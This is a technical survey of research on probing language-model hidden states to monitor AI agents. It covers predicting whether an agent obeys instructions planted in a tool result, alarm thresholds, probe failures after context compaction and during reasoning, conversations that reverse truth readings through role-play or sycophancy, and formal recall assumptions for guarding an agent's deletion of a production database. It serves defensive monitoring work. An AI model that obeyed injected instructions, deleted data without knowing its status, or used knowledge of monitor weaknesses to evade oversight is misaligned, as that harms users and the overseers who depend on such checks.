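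In Gao's main experiment, an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B received a tool result containing planted instructions, and monitors had to predict whether the agent would follow them. A probe at the last token of the agent's next request had an AUROC of 0.803, compared with 0.786 for a text monitor that combined word statistics with forecasts from a larger model, and 0.799 for the probe and text monitor together. The text monitor had been slightly ahead in cross-validation on the development data, so the experiment provides no evidence that the hidden states added anything. Hidden states did help in two simpler tasks. Adding them to a word-based monitor raised detection of high-stakes requests from 38 to 64 per cent, and of upcoming refusals from 61 to 72 per cent, at thresholds meant to allow 5 per cent false alarms.

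A probe with a good AUROC can still make a poor alarm, because a company has to pick one threshold. In the experiment with planted instructions, a probe that averaged the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. But at the threshold for 5 per cent false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions at least once. On the test cases, thresholds meant to allow 10 per cent false alarms allowed 19 per cent for the last-token probe and 20 per cent for the text monitor.

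False alarms also accumulate over a task. If each reading has a false-alarm rate p, and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n readings is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten readings is 40 per cent. An agent probed at each of 40 steps would raise a false alarm in 87 per cent of its harmless tasks. Readings from the same task resemble one another, so the true figure may be lower, but the company cannot calculate it from the rate per reading.

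Gao therefore calibrates on whole tasks. Take the highest score from each of m independent harmless tasks, and set the threshold at the highest of these. The threshold's true false-alarm rate can exceed α only if all m scores fell outside the top fraction α of the distribution, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep that probability at or below δ, we need:

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and 95 per cent confidence, m is 59. The 59 readings must come from independent tasks, not one long task, and the tasks must resemble those the agent will face. Gao set no threshold in an experiment with a web-browsing agent because there were only 23 independent groups of harmless tasks, too few even for a 10 per cent false-alarm rate.

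### When a summary changes the wording

Compaction may turn "B is, and will remain, a test copy" into "Safe to delete: B, D, F". The agent still has the information if the summariser is reliable, but a probe trained on plain sentences may no longer detect it.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested how well probes separate true from false statements when the wording changes. They altered the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, using an unusual word order, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered set, so a drop in performance would mean that truth had become harder to read in that form, not just that an old probe no longer fitted.

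With Llama 3.1 8B and simple factual statements, the AUROC was at least 0.96 for the original wording. The nonlinear probe's AUROC fell under every change to the text except negation. For typos, punctuation and word order, the drop was larger when the model assigned the text a lower probability. Translation caused a large drop even though it did not make the text less probable. The decline was about as steep for questions the model had answered correctly. It varied widely between models, and was small for Gemma-3 4B and largest for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested.

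Token position may explain some of the loss. The probes read the final token. Unusual word order can move the deciding word away from the end, and extra punctuation can add tokens after it. Haller and colleagues did not test other positions.

Haller and colleagues' results are only indirect evidence about summaries, which are usually fluent and free of typos. They did not test natural paraphrases, because these are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning. Bao and colleagues' tests are closer to an agent's situation, in which the probe stays the same while the wording changes. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success in this test, which is far too lenient for a guard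 on deletions. Probes trained on plain statements also carried over to question answering, including questions whose answers were in the supplied context.

### A reading for database B

A tester can avoid much of this difficulty by supplying the statement that the probe reads. The context may record B's status in any wording, but the probe always reads the same sentence at the same place. For the deletion at step 40, the procedure is:

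1. Copy the agent's text at the moment the requirement names. If the model has already begun to write the call, end the copy just before it.
2. Append "The status of database B is test" to one copy and "The status of database B is production" to another.
3. Run the model on both copies and read the hidden state at the deciding word, "test" or "production". If the word has several tokens, read the last of them.
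4. Compare the two scores. A high score for "test" and a low one for "production" indicates that the model can find B's status in the text. If both are low, or both are high, treat the status as unknown.
5. Discard the copies and let the agent continue from the original text.

The deciding word in these sentences is also the last word, so the tester does not have to choose between the two positions. Text added later, such as "Is this correct?", cannot affect the probe's reading at that word.

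The probe should be trained on the same two sentences, placed after contexts like the agent's. Some contexts should describe the database as a test copy, some as a production database, and some should omit its status. They should also include production databases with names like "test-orders", because otherwise the probe may learn to rely on the name. The published probes are a poor substitute because most were trained on facts such as the locations of cities, which a model learns in training and does not need to find in its context.

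The appended sentence changes the agent's state but not what can be inferred about B from the text, provided that the tester always appends both versions, whatever B's real status. Adding the same sentence to two contexts leaves them identical only if they were identical before. But the model now processes a sentence about B's status, and at the deciding word it can look back for evidence. It may never have done so in the original run before it wrote the deletion. A high score therefore shows that the model can find B's status when given a sentence about it. This is closer to algorithmic knowledge, X, than to a record of what led the agent to delete B.

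The model may also treat the appended sentence as evidence. If the copy presents "The status of database B is test" as a message from the user, a model that trusts its users will learn from it that B is a test copy. A tester can check for this by running the probe on contexts that omit B's status, where it should report "unknown". If the probe scores "test" highly there, it is responding to the tester's sentence or to the database's name, and a high score at step 40 is not evidence that the summary kept B's status.

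## How readings change during reasoning and conversation

Even a tester who always reads the probe at the same word of the same sentence has to choose when to append that sentence. At step 40, the storage agent may write several hundred tokens of reasoning before it calls the deletion tool. The score for "B is a test copy" could be low at the start of that reasoning and high at the end. It could also drift over the preceding 39 steps, even if the user's message stays in the context throughout.

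### Answers that a probe can read early

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) probed the hidden states of five small instruction-tuned models just before they began to reason, at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question, and the researchers used the probe to predict the answer a model would give after reasoning. The probe's direction was the difference between the average hidden states that preceded "yes" and "no" answers.

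The probe's AUROC was at least 0.98 for spotting anachronisms and for judging social behaviour, and 0.81 to 0.96 for judging whether a statement about sports was plausible. It was lowest for logical deduction, at 0.69 to 0.88, which was also the task where reasoning helped the models most. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on that task from 65 to 90 per cent.

Cox and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction affects the answer by adding a multiple of that direction to the hidden states at every token after the prompt. They also tested random vectors of the same length at right angles to it, because a large enough vector in any direction can reduce a model to guessing, which flips half of all yes-or-no answers. The probe's direction flipped more answers than the random vectors in every case. Some steered models gave a false premise that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel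 Messi plays basketball. Others reasoned correctly and then drew a conclusion that did not follow.

The push also acted on the tokens of the final answer, so it may partly have favoured an answer word instead of changing an earlier decision. It had little success with a model trained specifically to reason. An answer that is readable early can still change. When the researchers replaced the models' reasoning on anachronisms with misleading reasoning, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

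Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, through their reasoning. They compared three ways of finding the final answer early:

- a probe that takes a weighted average over all the hidden states so far;
- cutting the reasoning short and forcing the model to answer;
- a second language model that reads the text and names an answer only if the text indicates one.

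On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the text reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the slopes of the probe's and the text reader's accuracy differed by an average of 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS showed a weaker contrast between the two benchmarks, with average differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

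Even a confident early reading can reverse. On one question about Python, the probe for DeepSeek-R1 reached 90 per cent confidence in an answer that was correct only for Python 2. At step 38 the model identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentence at which a model's answer settles. They cut the reasoning after each sentence i, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence in it, p_i. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise, p_i − p_(i−1). In gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, this rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The boundary came after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning tokens in a Gemma 4 model and after 43 to 68 per cent in gpt-oss-20b. These figures cover only cases in which the model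 was wrong without reasoning and became much more confident with it.

They then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems. With 20 per cent of the numbers changed, the model kept its original answer in 61 per cent of runs when the changes came before the boundary and in 95 per cent when they came after it. The comparison is uneven because the runs with later changes kept all the earlier reasoning intact.

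A test that cuts or corrupts text may also identify the sentence in which the model states its answer rather than the one in which it works the answer out. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-3B finished reasoning that ended in "The answer is …". Corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points, compared with 4 when that line was absent. Smaller models also tended to follow a wrong final line after correct reasoning, although a 32-billion-parameter model did so only about 1 per cent of the time.

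### A decision that becomes readable late

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied how Qwen3-8B chose whether to speak or stay silent after reading a group conversation. Mendi and Bent trained separate probes on the model's hidden states at four points in its reasoning. The AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.68 at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and 0.976 at the end. A classifier that saw only the words of the conversation reached 0.631, so the hidden states added little at the first three points.

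The same model can also make its choice earlier. After Mendi and Bent trained a copy to choose without reasoning, a probe predicted the copy's choice from the prompt alone with an AUROC of 0.997.

The flat stretch is weaker evidence than it seems that the model had not yet decided. The study had only 196 cases, and each probe read a single token. Boppana and colleagues found that such probes performed near chance in the middle of reasoning, even where probes that combined many tokens worked well. A token halfway through may be part of a name in one case and a comma in another, whereas the last token before or after the reasoning has the same role every time. The late reading is also uncertain, because a probe there may pick up a conclusion that the model has just written.

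A behavioural test suggests that the first half of the reasoning influenced the decision before the probes could read it. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed many decisions, but replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed even more.

### The next name or the final answer

A model that compares several candidate answers writes their names as it reasons. Just before it writes "C", its hidden state must contain whatever it needs to produce "C". If C is also the final answer, a probe for the final answer can succeed by detecting that the next word is "C".

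Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, designed a control for this. They used DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles in which rules pick out one of several candidates. In each correct solution, they found the first mention of a wrong candidate, kept it only if the right one had not yet appeared, and read the hidden state at the token just before it. At that token, the next name and the final answer are always different. They then fitted the same kind of reader twice, once to each target:

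s_k = (Ux)ᵀ(Va_k)

Here x is the hidden state, a_k is a vector for candidate k, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce each vector to four numbers. The reader picks the candidate with the highest score s_k.

The two targets have different chance levels. With K candidates, a guess at the final answer is right with probability 1/K. The next name is always a wrong candidate, so a reader that has learned to avoid the right one succeeds with probability 1/(K − 1). The study therefore compares how far each accuracy exceeds its own chance level:

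gap = (accuracy for next name − chance) − (accuracy for final answer − chance)

| Model | Next name (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |

Han and colleagues also checked that the reader could detect a final answer if one was there. They added the right candidate's vector to Qwen's hidden states and refitted the reader. At a tenth of the full strength, its accuracy for the final answer was 0.317, clearly above the observed 0.221. The reader could therefore detect a signal of this form, though the model might encode its answer in a different form.

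The timing of a reading can give a false impression of a decision. Sixteen tokens before Qwen's conclusion first named the answer, the reader identified it with an accuracy of 0.182, which is chance. Accuracy rose to 0.393 four tokens before the name and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after. It fell because the model had finished writing the name, and the model is unlikely to have changed its answer within those last three tokens.

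In an exploratory test, the researchers replaced the hidden state before one candidate's name with the hidden state before another candidate's name. The model then wrote the second name in 70 per cent of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent.

The same control gave the opposite result on MMLU. Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice questions, and the reader could use all the preceding hidden states. At positions where the next option letter differed from the model's final choice, the reader's accuracy was 0.628 above baseline for the final choice and 0.230 above baseline for the next letter. Its accuracy for the final choice was already 0.402 above baseline before the model had mentioned any option.

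The model, task, positions and reader all differed between the two experiments, so it is unclear what reversed the result. The final choice is also an easier target, since it stays the same throughout a question while the next letter keeps changing. Han and colleagues tried a matched comparison, but their probes for the next name did not train properly on DecisionDepth. They rightly did not treat this failure as evidence that the information was missing.

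If the storage agent considers databases A, B and C in turn as it reasons, a probe for "the database it will delete" may point to each one just before its name appears. As a control, a tester should fit a second probe to predict the next database name at the same positions before treating the first probe's output as a sign of what the agent has chosen.

### What each test of timing can show

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid the problem of training a probe. They compute the model's own probabilities for fixed wordings of the two possible answers and compare them at each token t:

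δ_t = log P(yes) − log P(no)

An answer counts as settled from the first token at which δ_t favours the eventual answer by at least 2, provided δ_t doesn't switch sides before the answer becomes visible. A δ_t of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 88 per cent for "yes" and 12 per cent for "no". In short responses by Qwen3-4B, answers settled on average 17 to 31 tokens before they appeared.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
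|---|---|---|
| Probe for the final answer | a classifier can predict the answer from the hidden states so far | whether it detects the next word, and whether the model uses the signal |
| Forced answer | what the model would answer if it had to stop | whether it would have changed its answer by continuing |
| Probabilities of fixed wordings | which of those wordings the model currently favours | how much depends on the wordings chosen |
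| Steering | a push along the probe's direction changes the answer | whether the push changes a decision or only the answer word |
| Corrupted reasoning | the answer depends on that part of the text | whether that part contains the working or just states the result |

### A settled answer, a correct belief and knowledge

A model can settle on a wrong answer before stating it. Qwen3-4B compared two sums correctly in 84 per cent of cases, but the answer it favoured just before its verdict always matched that verdict, including when it was wrong. Zhang and colleagues found eight wrong answers that had settled an average of 19 tokens before they appeared. On the 102 MMLU questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the reader used by Han and colleagues found the model's own answer 80 per cent of the time and the correct one 12 per cent of the time.

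David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, used a probe on Qwen3-8B's first four reasoning tokens to predict whether the model would solve a mathematics problem, with an AUROC of 0.84. Part of that success came from telling easy problems from hard ones. The AUROC was 0.77 among easy problems alone and 0.72 among hard ones.

The storage agent's answer is settled if the model will call B a test copy whatever else it goes on to write. If the answer is settled and B is a test copy, the agent has a correct belief. Whether the agent knows that B is a test copy, in the sense of K, depends on its text and on R, not on the answer it will give.

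If the summary kept the user's sentence about B, the agent knows B's status from the first token of its reasoning, even if its answer doesn't settle until the last token. If the summary dropped the status, the agent may settle immediately on a correct guess without knowing that it is correct. Crossing a commitment boundary can therefore change algorithmic knowledge, X, but not K. A low score early in the reasoning is therefore a poor reason to block a deletion.

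### Truth directions that reverse during a conversation

Over a longer span, the relation between a probe's score and the truth can change. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They wrote yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and gave the model each question with both possible answers. They then trained a linear classifier on the model's representations at the "Yes" or "No" token to separate true answers from false ones.

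Let φ(q, a) be the classifier's score for answer a to question q, before its conversion to a probability. With a⁺ as the true answer and a⁻ as the false one, the margin for a set of questions is:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

If the true answer to a question scores 3 and the false one −2, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. A negative margin means the classifier rates the false answers as more factual overall.

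After the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation continued with two examples of reversed answers, the margin reversed, and the classifier rated false answers to ordinary science questions above true ones. It had apparently learned to recognise the answer expected from the model, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained new classifiers on questions asked both normally and on opposite day, always with the true answers as the target.

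They tested these sturdier classifiers over two conversations that other models had produced. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, but for questions about the topic of the conversation it became negative. The model's own answers changed too, as these accuracies show:

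| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The "true" answers about consciousness are open to dispute, so the chakras conversation is the clearer case.

The reversal also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, so it was not caused by replaying someone else's words. Science fiction stories moved the margin far less than the conversations did. The margin hardly moved after the model appeared to write a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and it moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma.

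The software only added text, so none of this is forgetting. A monitor that treated the falling score as lost knowledge would have been wrong.

### Three explanations for the reversal

One explanation is that the model's beliefs changed, since its answers changed along with the scores and it no longer answered any of the chakra questions correctly. But the changes were easy to undo. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores moved back and forth as Gemma took each side. After the chakras conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the margin most of the way back, though not above zero.

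Lampinen and colleagues think the model was more likely playing a role. This would explain why the scores followed the speaker in the argument and why an openly fictional story had so little effect. It would also explain why general facts survived, since a character who believes in chakras can still know that sound does not travel through a vacuum.

The classifier may also never have measured truth. Training on opposite day rules out that it detects the expected answer, but not other alternatives. For example, it might detect what the current speaker believes. Someone playing opposite day still believes the real answers and openly reverses them, so such a classifier would pass that test and still reverse in the chakras conversation. The evidence does not separate this from the role-playing explanation. Both explanations may be right, with the model playing a role and the classifier detecting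 that role's beliefs.

The last possibility matters most for a guard on deletions. If a user insists for twenty turns that a production database is only a test copy, the probe's reading might reflect what the model has come to accept in the conversation rather than what its evidence supports. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, so a test on a small model may miss it.

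### Before a falling score counts as forgetting

Suppose the probe gives "B is a test copy" a high score at step 10 and a low one at step 40, after compaction. A tester should first check whether the remaining text still contains the user's sentence in a form that settles B's status. If it does, the agent has not forgotten that status, whatever the probe's score. If the sentence is gone, its loss may have caused the drop, but the score may also have dropped anyway. Four further checks help to tell these two cases apart.

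To check that the probe still works at step 40, the tester can apply it to reference questions whose answers are still in the text. For example, if the user also described databases C and D, and both descriptions are still there, the probe should classify them correctly. Reference questions about general facts are not enough, because in the chakras conversation the scores on general facts held while the scores on the topic itself reversed. *Don't Ask* (2026) includes a similar check for probes that measure states such as interest and impulsivity. At turns 2 to 10, the probes still separated opposite instructed states in all 32 combinations of model and concept, though less sharply than at turn 1 for two of the four concepts.

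A more direct check is to put the lost sentence back into a copy of the step-40 text and read the probe again. If the score recovers, the missing sentence explains the fall. Because any insertion may move the score, the tester should also try a neutral sentence of the same length. The tester should then try "B is, and will remain, in production", which should lower the score. If the score stays low with the true sentence restored, the probe no longer works at that step.

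Refitting the probe on step-40 texts from many tasks shows whether the information has only changed form. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a linear readout of δ_t correlated with the true value at about 0.95 within one prompt format, but at only 0.38 to 0.44 when it was trained on a format with different wording. A readout trained on several formats together did well on all of them. The information was therefore present in each format, although a direction fitted on one did not work reliably on another. Similarly, when Mendi and Bent moved a probe from three-line extracts to full conversations, it performed near chance.

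A refitted probe's failure is informative only if the probe could have succeeded. To check this, the tester can train the same kind of probe on the texts with the sentence restored. If it separates test copies from production databases there but not in the compacted texts, poor training is an unlikely cause of the failure. A comparison between step 10 and step 40 must also use the same tasks at both steps, because the tasks still running at step 40 may be harder. In David's study, the probe seemed to get worse as the reasoning went on, but mainly because the easy problems had finished and dropped out. Of 1,500 cases at the fourth token, 566 remained at the 512th.

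The last check is behavioural. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to question a model without affecting its work. After each turn, the researchers copy the whole dialogue, ask their question in the copy, and continue from the original. A tester can use this method to ask about B's status in pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the user called B a test copy or a production database. If the model's answers still match what the user said about B, the model can still use that information.

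Models also change their answers to agree with users, so a changed answer alone does not prove forgetting. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), the verdict on the model's position stayed the same over all five turns in only 31.5 per cent of 289 conversations. In 44 per cent, the model's position did not match the user's at the start but did at the end.

The likely results differ for each cause:

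| Check at step 40 | B's status is lost | The probe's direction has moved | Role or user pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference questions about C and D | still correct | also fail | may fail if the conversation disputes them |
| Sentence about B restored | score recovers | score stays low | score may stay low |
| Refitted probe | cannot find B's status | finds it | may find it |
| Question in a separate copy | answers no longer depend on B's status | answers still correct | answers follow the role or the user |

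A score can fall for more than one reason. Suppose the score for B falls from 4.0 to 0.5, while the scores for C and D fall from 4.0 to 3.4. If restoring the sentence brings B back to 3.4, the missing text accounts for 2.9 points of B's 3.5-point drop, and the remaining 0.6 is drift that C and D share.

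## Which recall assumptions can be defended

The summary at step 30 invalidates any proof that relies on perfect recall to show that the storage agent still knows at step 40 what it knew at step 3. An engineer who still wants to prove deletes(x) → K test(x) needs an assumption about memory that the software can satisfy. The six candidates range from recall of the whole run to no recall.

### Recall of the whole run

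If the agent's present state fixes the whole sequence of its earlier ones, the engineer can use the axiom KT1, K□φ → □Kφ, and a single message at step 3 is enough for every later step. There is a similar rule for facts that do not last. Let ◆φ mean that φ is true now or was true earlier. Bollig calls the following rule non-forgetting:

Kφ → □K◆φ

If the agent knows φ, it will always know that φ was once true. This follows from KT1, because ◆φ stays true once φ has been true.

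To guarantee perfect recall, the software must only append to the text in the context window, because the assumption fails as soon as a rewrite gives two different histories the same text. When the window is full, the software has to stop the task or hand it to a person. That is acceptable for a refund decision that takes a dozen model calls, but not for an agent that works through hundreds of steps.

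### Recall since the last rewrite

Between rewrites the text only grows, so the engineer can assume perfect recall within each stretch. The condition is that if two points have the same local state, the agent has gone through the same sequence of local states since the last rewrite in both runs. (The start of a run counts as a rewrite.) Let ρ be true at the first moment after a rewrite, and let α W β mean that α holds until β does, or forever if β never does. Then:

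K□φ → Kφ ∧ ○(Kφ W ρ)

If an agent knows that φ will always hold, it continues to know φ until the next rewrite. The proof is the same as for KT1, except that the matching moment in the other run lies within that run's current stretch.

This covers steps 3 to 29 for database B. At step 30, the engineer must start again from the new text and show that the summary itself establishes B's status.

The software has to label every summary and every addition so that the text shows where the current stretch began. It also has to count removing old tool results or reasoning as a rewrite. If it removes something before nearly every call, the stretches become so short that the assumption is almost useless.

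### Recall of pinned facts

Instead of recalling everything, the agent can keep a chosen set of messages, such as everything the user says about the status of a database. The software copies these into a part of the text that the model cannot write to, and puts them back after every rewrite. At every point, that part contains exactly the chosen messages received so far. Two points with the same text therefore have the same pinned messages, and for every chosen message m:

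◆said(m) → K◆said(m)

The agent knows that the user said m, but m may not be true. To conclude that B is a test copy, the engineer must also assume that in every run where the user sends this message, B is a test copy from then on. This follows if the user is always right about databases, because the message says that B "is, and will remain" a test copy.

Suppose the user had said only "B is a test copy" at step 3. The words would still be in the context at step 40, but B could have gone into production at step 20, so the agent would know only that B was a test copy at step 3. A permission can also expire while its text stays pinned, so one that ends at step 50 needs a reliable step counter beside it. Each pinned message should carry its source and date, and the software needs a way to mark it as withdrawn.

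Zerhoudi and colleagues work out what compaction must guarantee for text that has to survive it. The token budget must be at least the total length of the protected items, which in their scheme are rules and procedures. With a smaller budget, the software has to find more room, accept a loss or split the material. If their checking program finds a rule missing after compaction, it restores the rule or, if there is no room, flags the result as unsafe. The program looks for a rule's negation and its object, so comparing the full wording would be safer for a rule with exceptions.

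None of this protects a fact that nobody pinned. If the software protects only rules, it may drop the sentence about B.

### Recall of the last n states

Some software keeps only the most recent messages. If o_t is what the agent receives at step t, its local state is:

(o_{t−n+1}, …, o_t)

Suppose one message is enough to show that φ will always hold. The agent then knows φ for n steps, including the step when the message arrives, because every history with the same window contains that message. If the conclusion depends on two messages that arrive d steps apart, the agent knows φ for only n − d steps. The storage agent needs a window of at least 38 steps to use the message from step 3 at step 40.

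The engineer therefore has to know in advance how far back the agent will need to look. *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic under Bounded Recall* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Yu, 2020) gives an example in which two trains share a tunnel, and a train leaves the queue after waiting for three time steps. A train that remembers only its present state cannot tell how long it has waited, but a memory window of five is enough.

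A model checker can handle any finite memory by making it part of the system's state, as Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano explain in *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024). The checker replaces each state s with a pair (s, m), where m is what the agent remembers. Two pairs look the same to the agent if its present observation and m are the same in both. Because the present state now includes everything the agent remembers, the checker can use an algorithm for agents without memory. If a finite-state machine describes the memory, the computation this step requires grows polynomially with the size of the model and the machine, but exponentially with the number of agents.

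With L possible observations, there are Lⁿ windows of length n, so the work of verifying them grows exponentially in n, and doubly exponentially in the number of digits needed to write n. Even if the engineer reduces each message to one of three values ("B is a test copy", "B is in production" or nothing about B), a window of 38 messages has 3³⁸ possible contents, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸, whereas a memory that stores only the latest statement about B has three. For a question known in advance, a pinned fact therefore takes far less work to verify than a long window.

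For a fixed window, Belardinelli and colleagues show that model checking their logic is PSPACE-complete, the same class as for agents without memory. In practice, computation time still rises steeply. They tested a protocol in which a receiver confirms a transmission only after N different numbers arrive in N consecutive packets. With N = 3, building the model took 0.3 seconds when agents remembered two earlier states, 10 seconds with three and 504 seconds with four. With N = 4 and four earlier states, it took more than 5,000 seconds.

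### Recall through a searchable log

The software may instead store every message in a log that the agent can search. If the log is part of the environment, the assumption is that a search for x puts every stored message m about x into the agent's text. This assumption concerns what the agent could find out, and it guarantees K◆said(m) only after the search.

The engineer can use this by requiring the software to search the log for x before every delete(x), add the result to the text, and refuse the deletion if the result does not settle x's status. The proof then rests on text that the agent has when it acts.

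The log must store messages unchanged, with their source and time, and a search must return every entry about x, or at least the latest. This can fail if the user called B "the staging copy" and the search looks only for "B". It can also fail if the log mixes the agent's guesses with the user's messages, or if the agent can skip the search.

### No recall beyond the present input

Under the weakest recall assumption, the agent's local state is the text of the current call, and nothing is assumed about how that text relates to earlier ones. The engineer can still use the S5 laws and the laws of time, but no axiom that carries knowledge from one moment to the next. The agent knows that B is a test copy only if this follows from the current text.

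The software must put everything an action requires into the call that leads to it, in a form that occurs only when the information is true. The engineer has to prove K test(x) again at each deletion, which is more work, but the proof doesn't depend on what any rewrite preserved. Under this assumption, the analyst can underestimate what the agent knows if the model also receives something the analyst cannot read, such as an encrypted compaction item.

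The table applies the six assumptions to database B. As before, the summary omits B's status, and another run with the same text has B in production. One message arrives at each step.

| Assumption | What the software does | Can the engineer prove K test(B) at step 40? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the whole run | summarises at step 30 | yes, but from a false assumption |
| Recall since the last rewrite | summarises at step 30 | no, the proof stops at step 29 |
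| Recall of pinned facts | summarises, then puts the user's message back | yes |
| Recall of the last n states | keeps the last n messages | yes, if n is at least 38 |
| Recall through a searchable log | summarises, but stores the message | only after a search has returned the message |
| Present input only | summarises at step 30 | no |

### How knowledge grows with memory

An engineer rarely knows exactly how much an agent remembers, so it helps to know whether it is safe to overestimate or underestimate its memory. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2013) defines three kinds of agent over the same histories. The first has only its present observation, the second also has the time, and the third remembers every observation so far. The state of each of the first two can be computed from the state of the next,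 by dropping the time or the earlier observations respectively.

In general, let w be an agent's state with less memory and s its state with more, where w = f(s) for some function f. Write K_w and K_s for knowledge based on each. If φ does not contain K, then:

K_w φ → K_s φ

The proof is the same as for the log and the text computed from it. Any two points with the same s also have the same w, so the points where φ must hold for the agent to know it with s are among those where φ must hold for the agent to know it with w. Because φ does not mention knowledge, whether it is true at those points does not depend on which memory the agent has.

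Adding a clock can be enough to change what an agent knows. In an example from Bozzelli and colleagues, an agent's present state looks the same as the initial one, but p is true only in the present state. Without a clock, the agent cannot tell the two states apart, so it does not know p. If it has a clock, it knows that one step has passed, which rules out the initial state. The only other one-step history ends in a state that looks different, so the agent knows p.

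The result compares different memories over the same set of runs. An agent running the program "if you know that x is a test copy, delete x" might delete more databases if it had a better memory, which would change the runs. Huang and van der Meyden point out that such a program can have no implementation, one or several, because the agent's knowledge depends on the runs, which in turn depend on its knowledge. The engineer should therefore take the runs of the agent as built and hold them constant when comparing assumptions about its memory.

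Some memories also cannot be ranked by the information they hold. A pinned message from step 3 and a window of the last ten messages each contain something the other lacks, so neither determines the other.

For a rule of the form "act only if you know φ", underestimating the agent's memory is safe, because if the agent would know φ with less memory, it also knows φ with the memory it has. Assuming perfect recall is unsafe, because the agent may have lost knowledge that it would have kept with perfect recall.

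For a rule of the form "never come to know φ", it is safer to assume too much recall than too little. If an agent with perfect recall would never know φ, the real agent will not know it either. Suppose a company wants its agent never to know who wrote an anonymous survey reply. At step 5 the agent reads that only one respondent works in Oslo, and at step 40 it reads a reply that mentions the Oslo office. With perfect recall, it would know who wrote the reply. The real agent may have lost the first fact through compaction, but the company should not rely on that to protect the respondent.

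### Secrets that arrive twice

Perfect recall is no longer the cautious assumption if the rule is "never learn φ" instead of "never know φ". *Very Static Enforcement of Dynamic Policies* (van Delft, Hunt and Sands, 2015) discusses a program that outputs a value x forever, although it is permitted to reveal x only once. An observer with perfect recall learns x from the first output and nothing from the later ones, so a rule that restricts only new knowledge accepts the program. An observer that has forgotten the first output learns x again from the second, which the rule forbids. A program can therefore be secure against an attacker with perfect recall but not against a weaker one, as Askarov and Chong showed in *Learning is Change in Knowledge* (2012).

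The same thing can happen to an agent that is permitted to use a customer's phone number only until step 20. Compaction removes the number at step 30, and a tool result shows it again at step 40. An analysis with perfect recall finds that the agent learned nothing at step 40, although it regained information it is no longer permitted to use. Learning φ means going from ¬Kφ to Kφ. More memory makes ¬Kφ harder to satisfy and Kφ easier, so the ordering result does not settle whether an agent with more memory learns more or less.

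A policy can avoid the problem by specifying whether earlier knowledge counts. *Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy* (2026) distinguishes persistent policies, under which an observer may keep what it has learned, from transient ones, under which having learned something earlier does not justify learning it again. Under a transient policy, showing the phone number again is a violation regardless of what the agent remembers.

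Van Delft and colleagues show that requiring a program to reveal nothing new to any observer, however forgetful, can rule out a harmless program. Suppose a program outputs x, which is 0 or 1, while revealing it is allowed, and then always outputs 2. One observer returns to its initial state after seeing 0, and so forgets the value. When it then sees 2, it enters a state that it can reach only if x was 0. It now knows x again, although the program outputs 2 whatever x is.

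Their solution assumes that every observer knows how many outputs it has seen. After one output, this observer's state already implies that x is 0, and it learned this when it was allowed to learn it. Their definition also ignores anything that the number of outputs alone reveals. With these changes, a program is secure against all observers exactly when it is secure against the one that remembers only the count. A tester then needs to check only that observer, which is the worst case.

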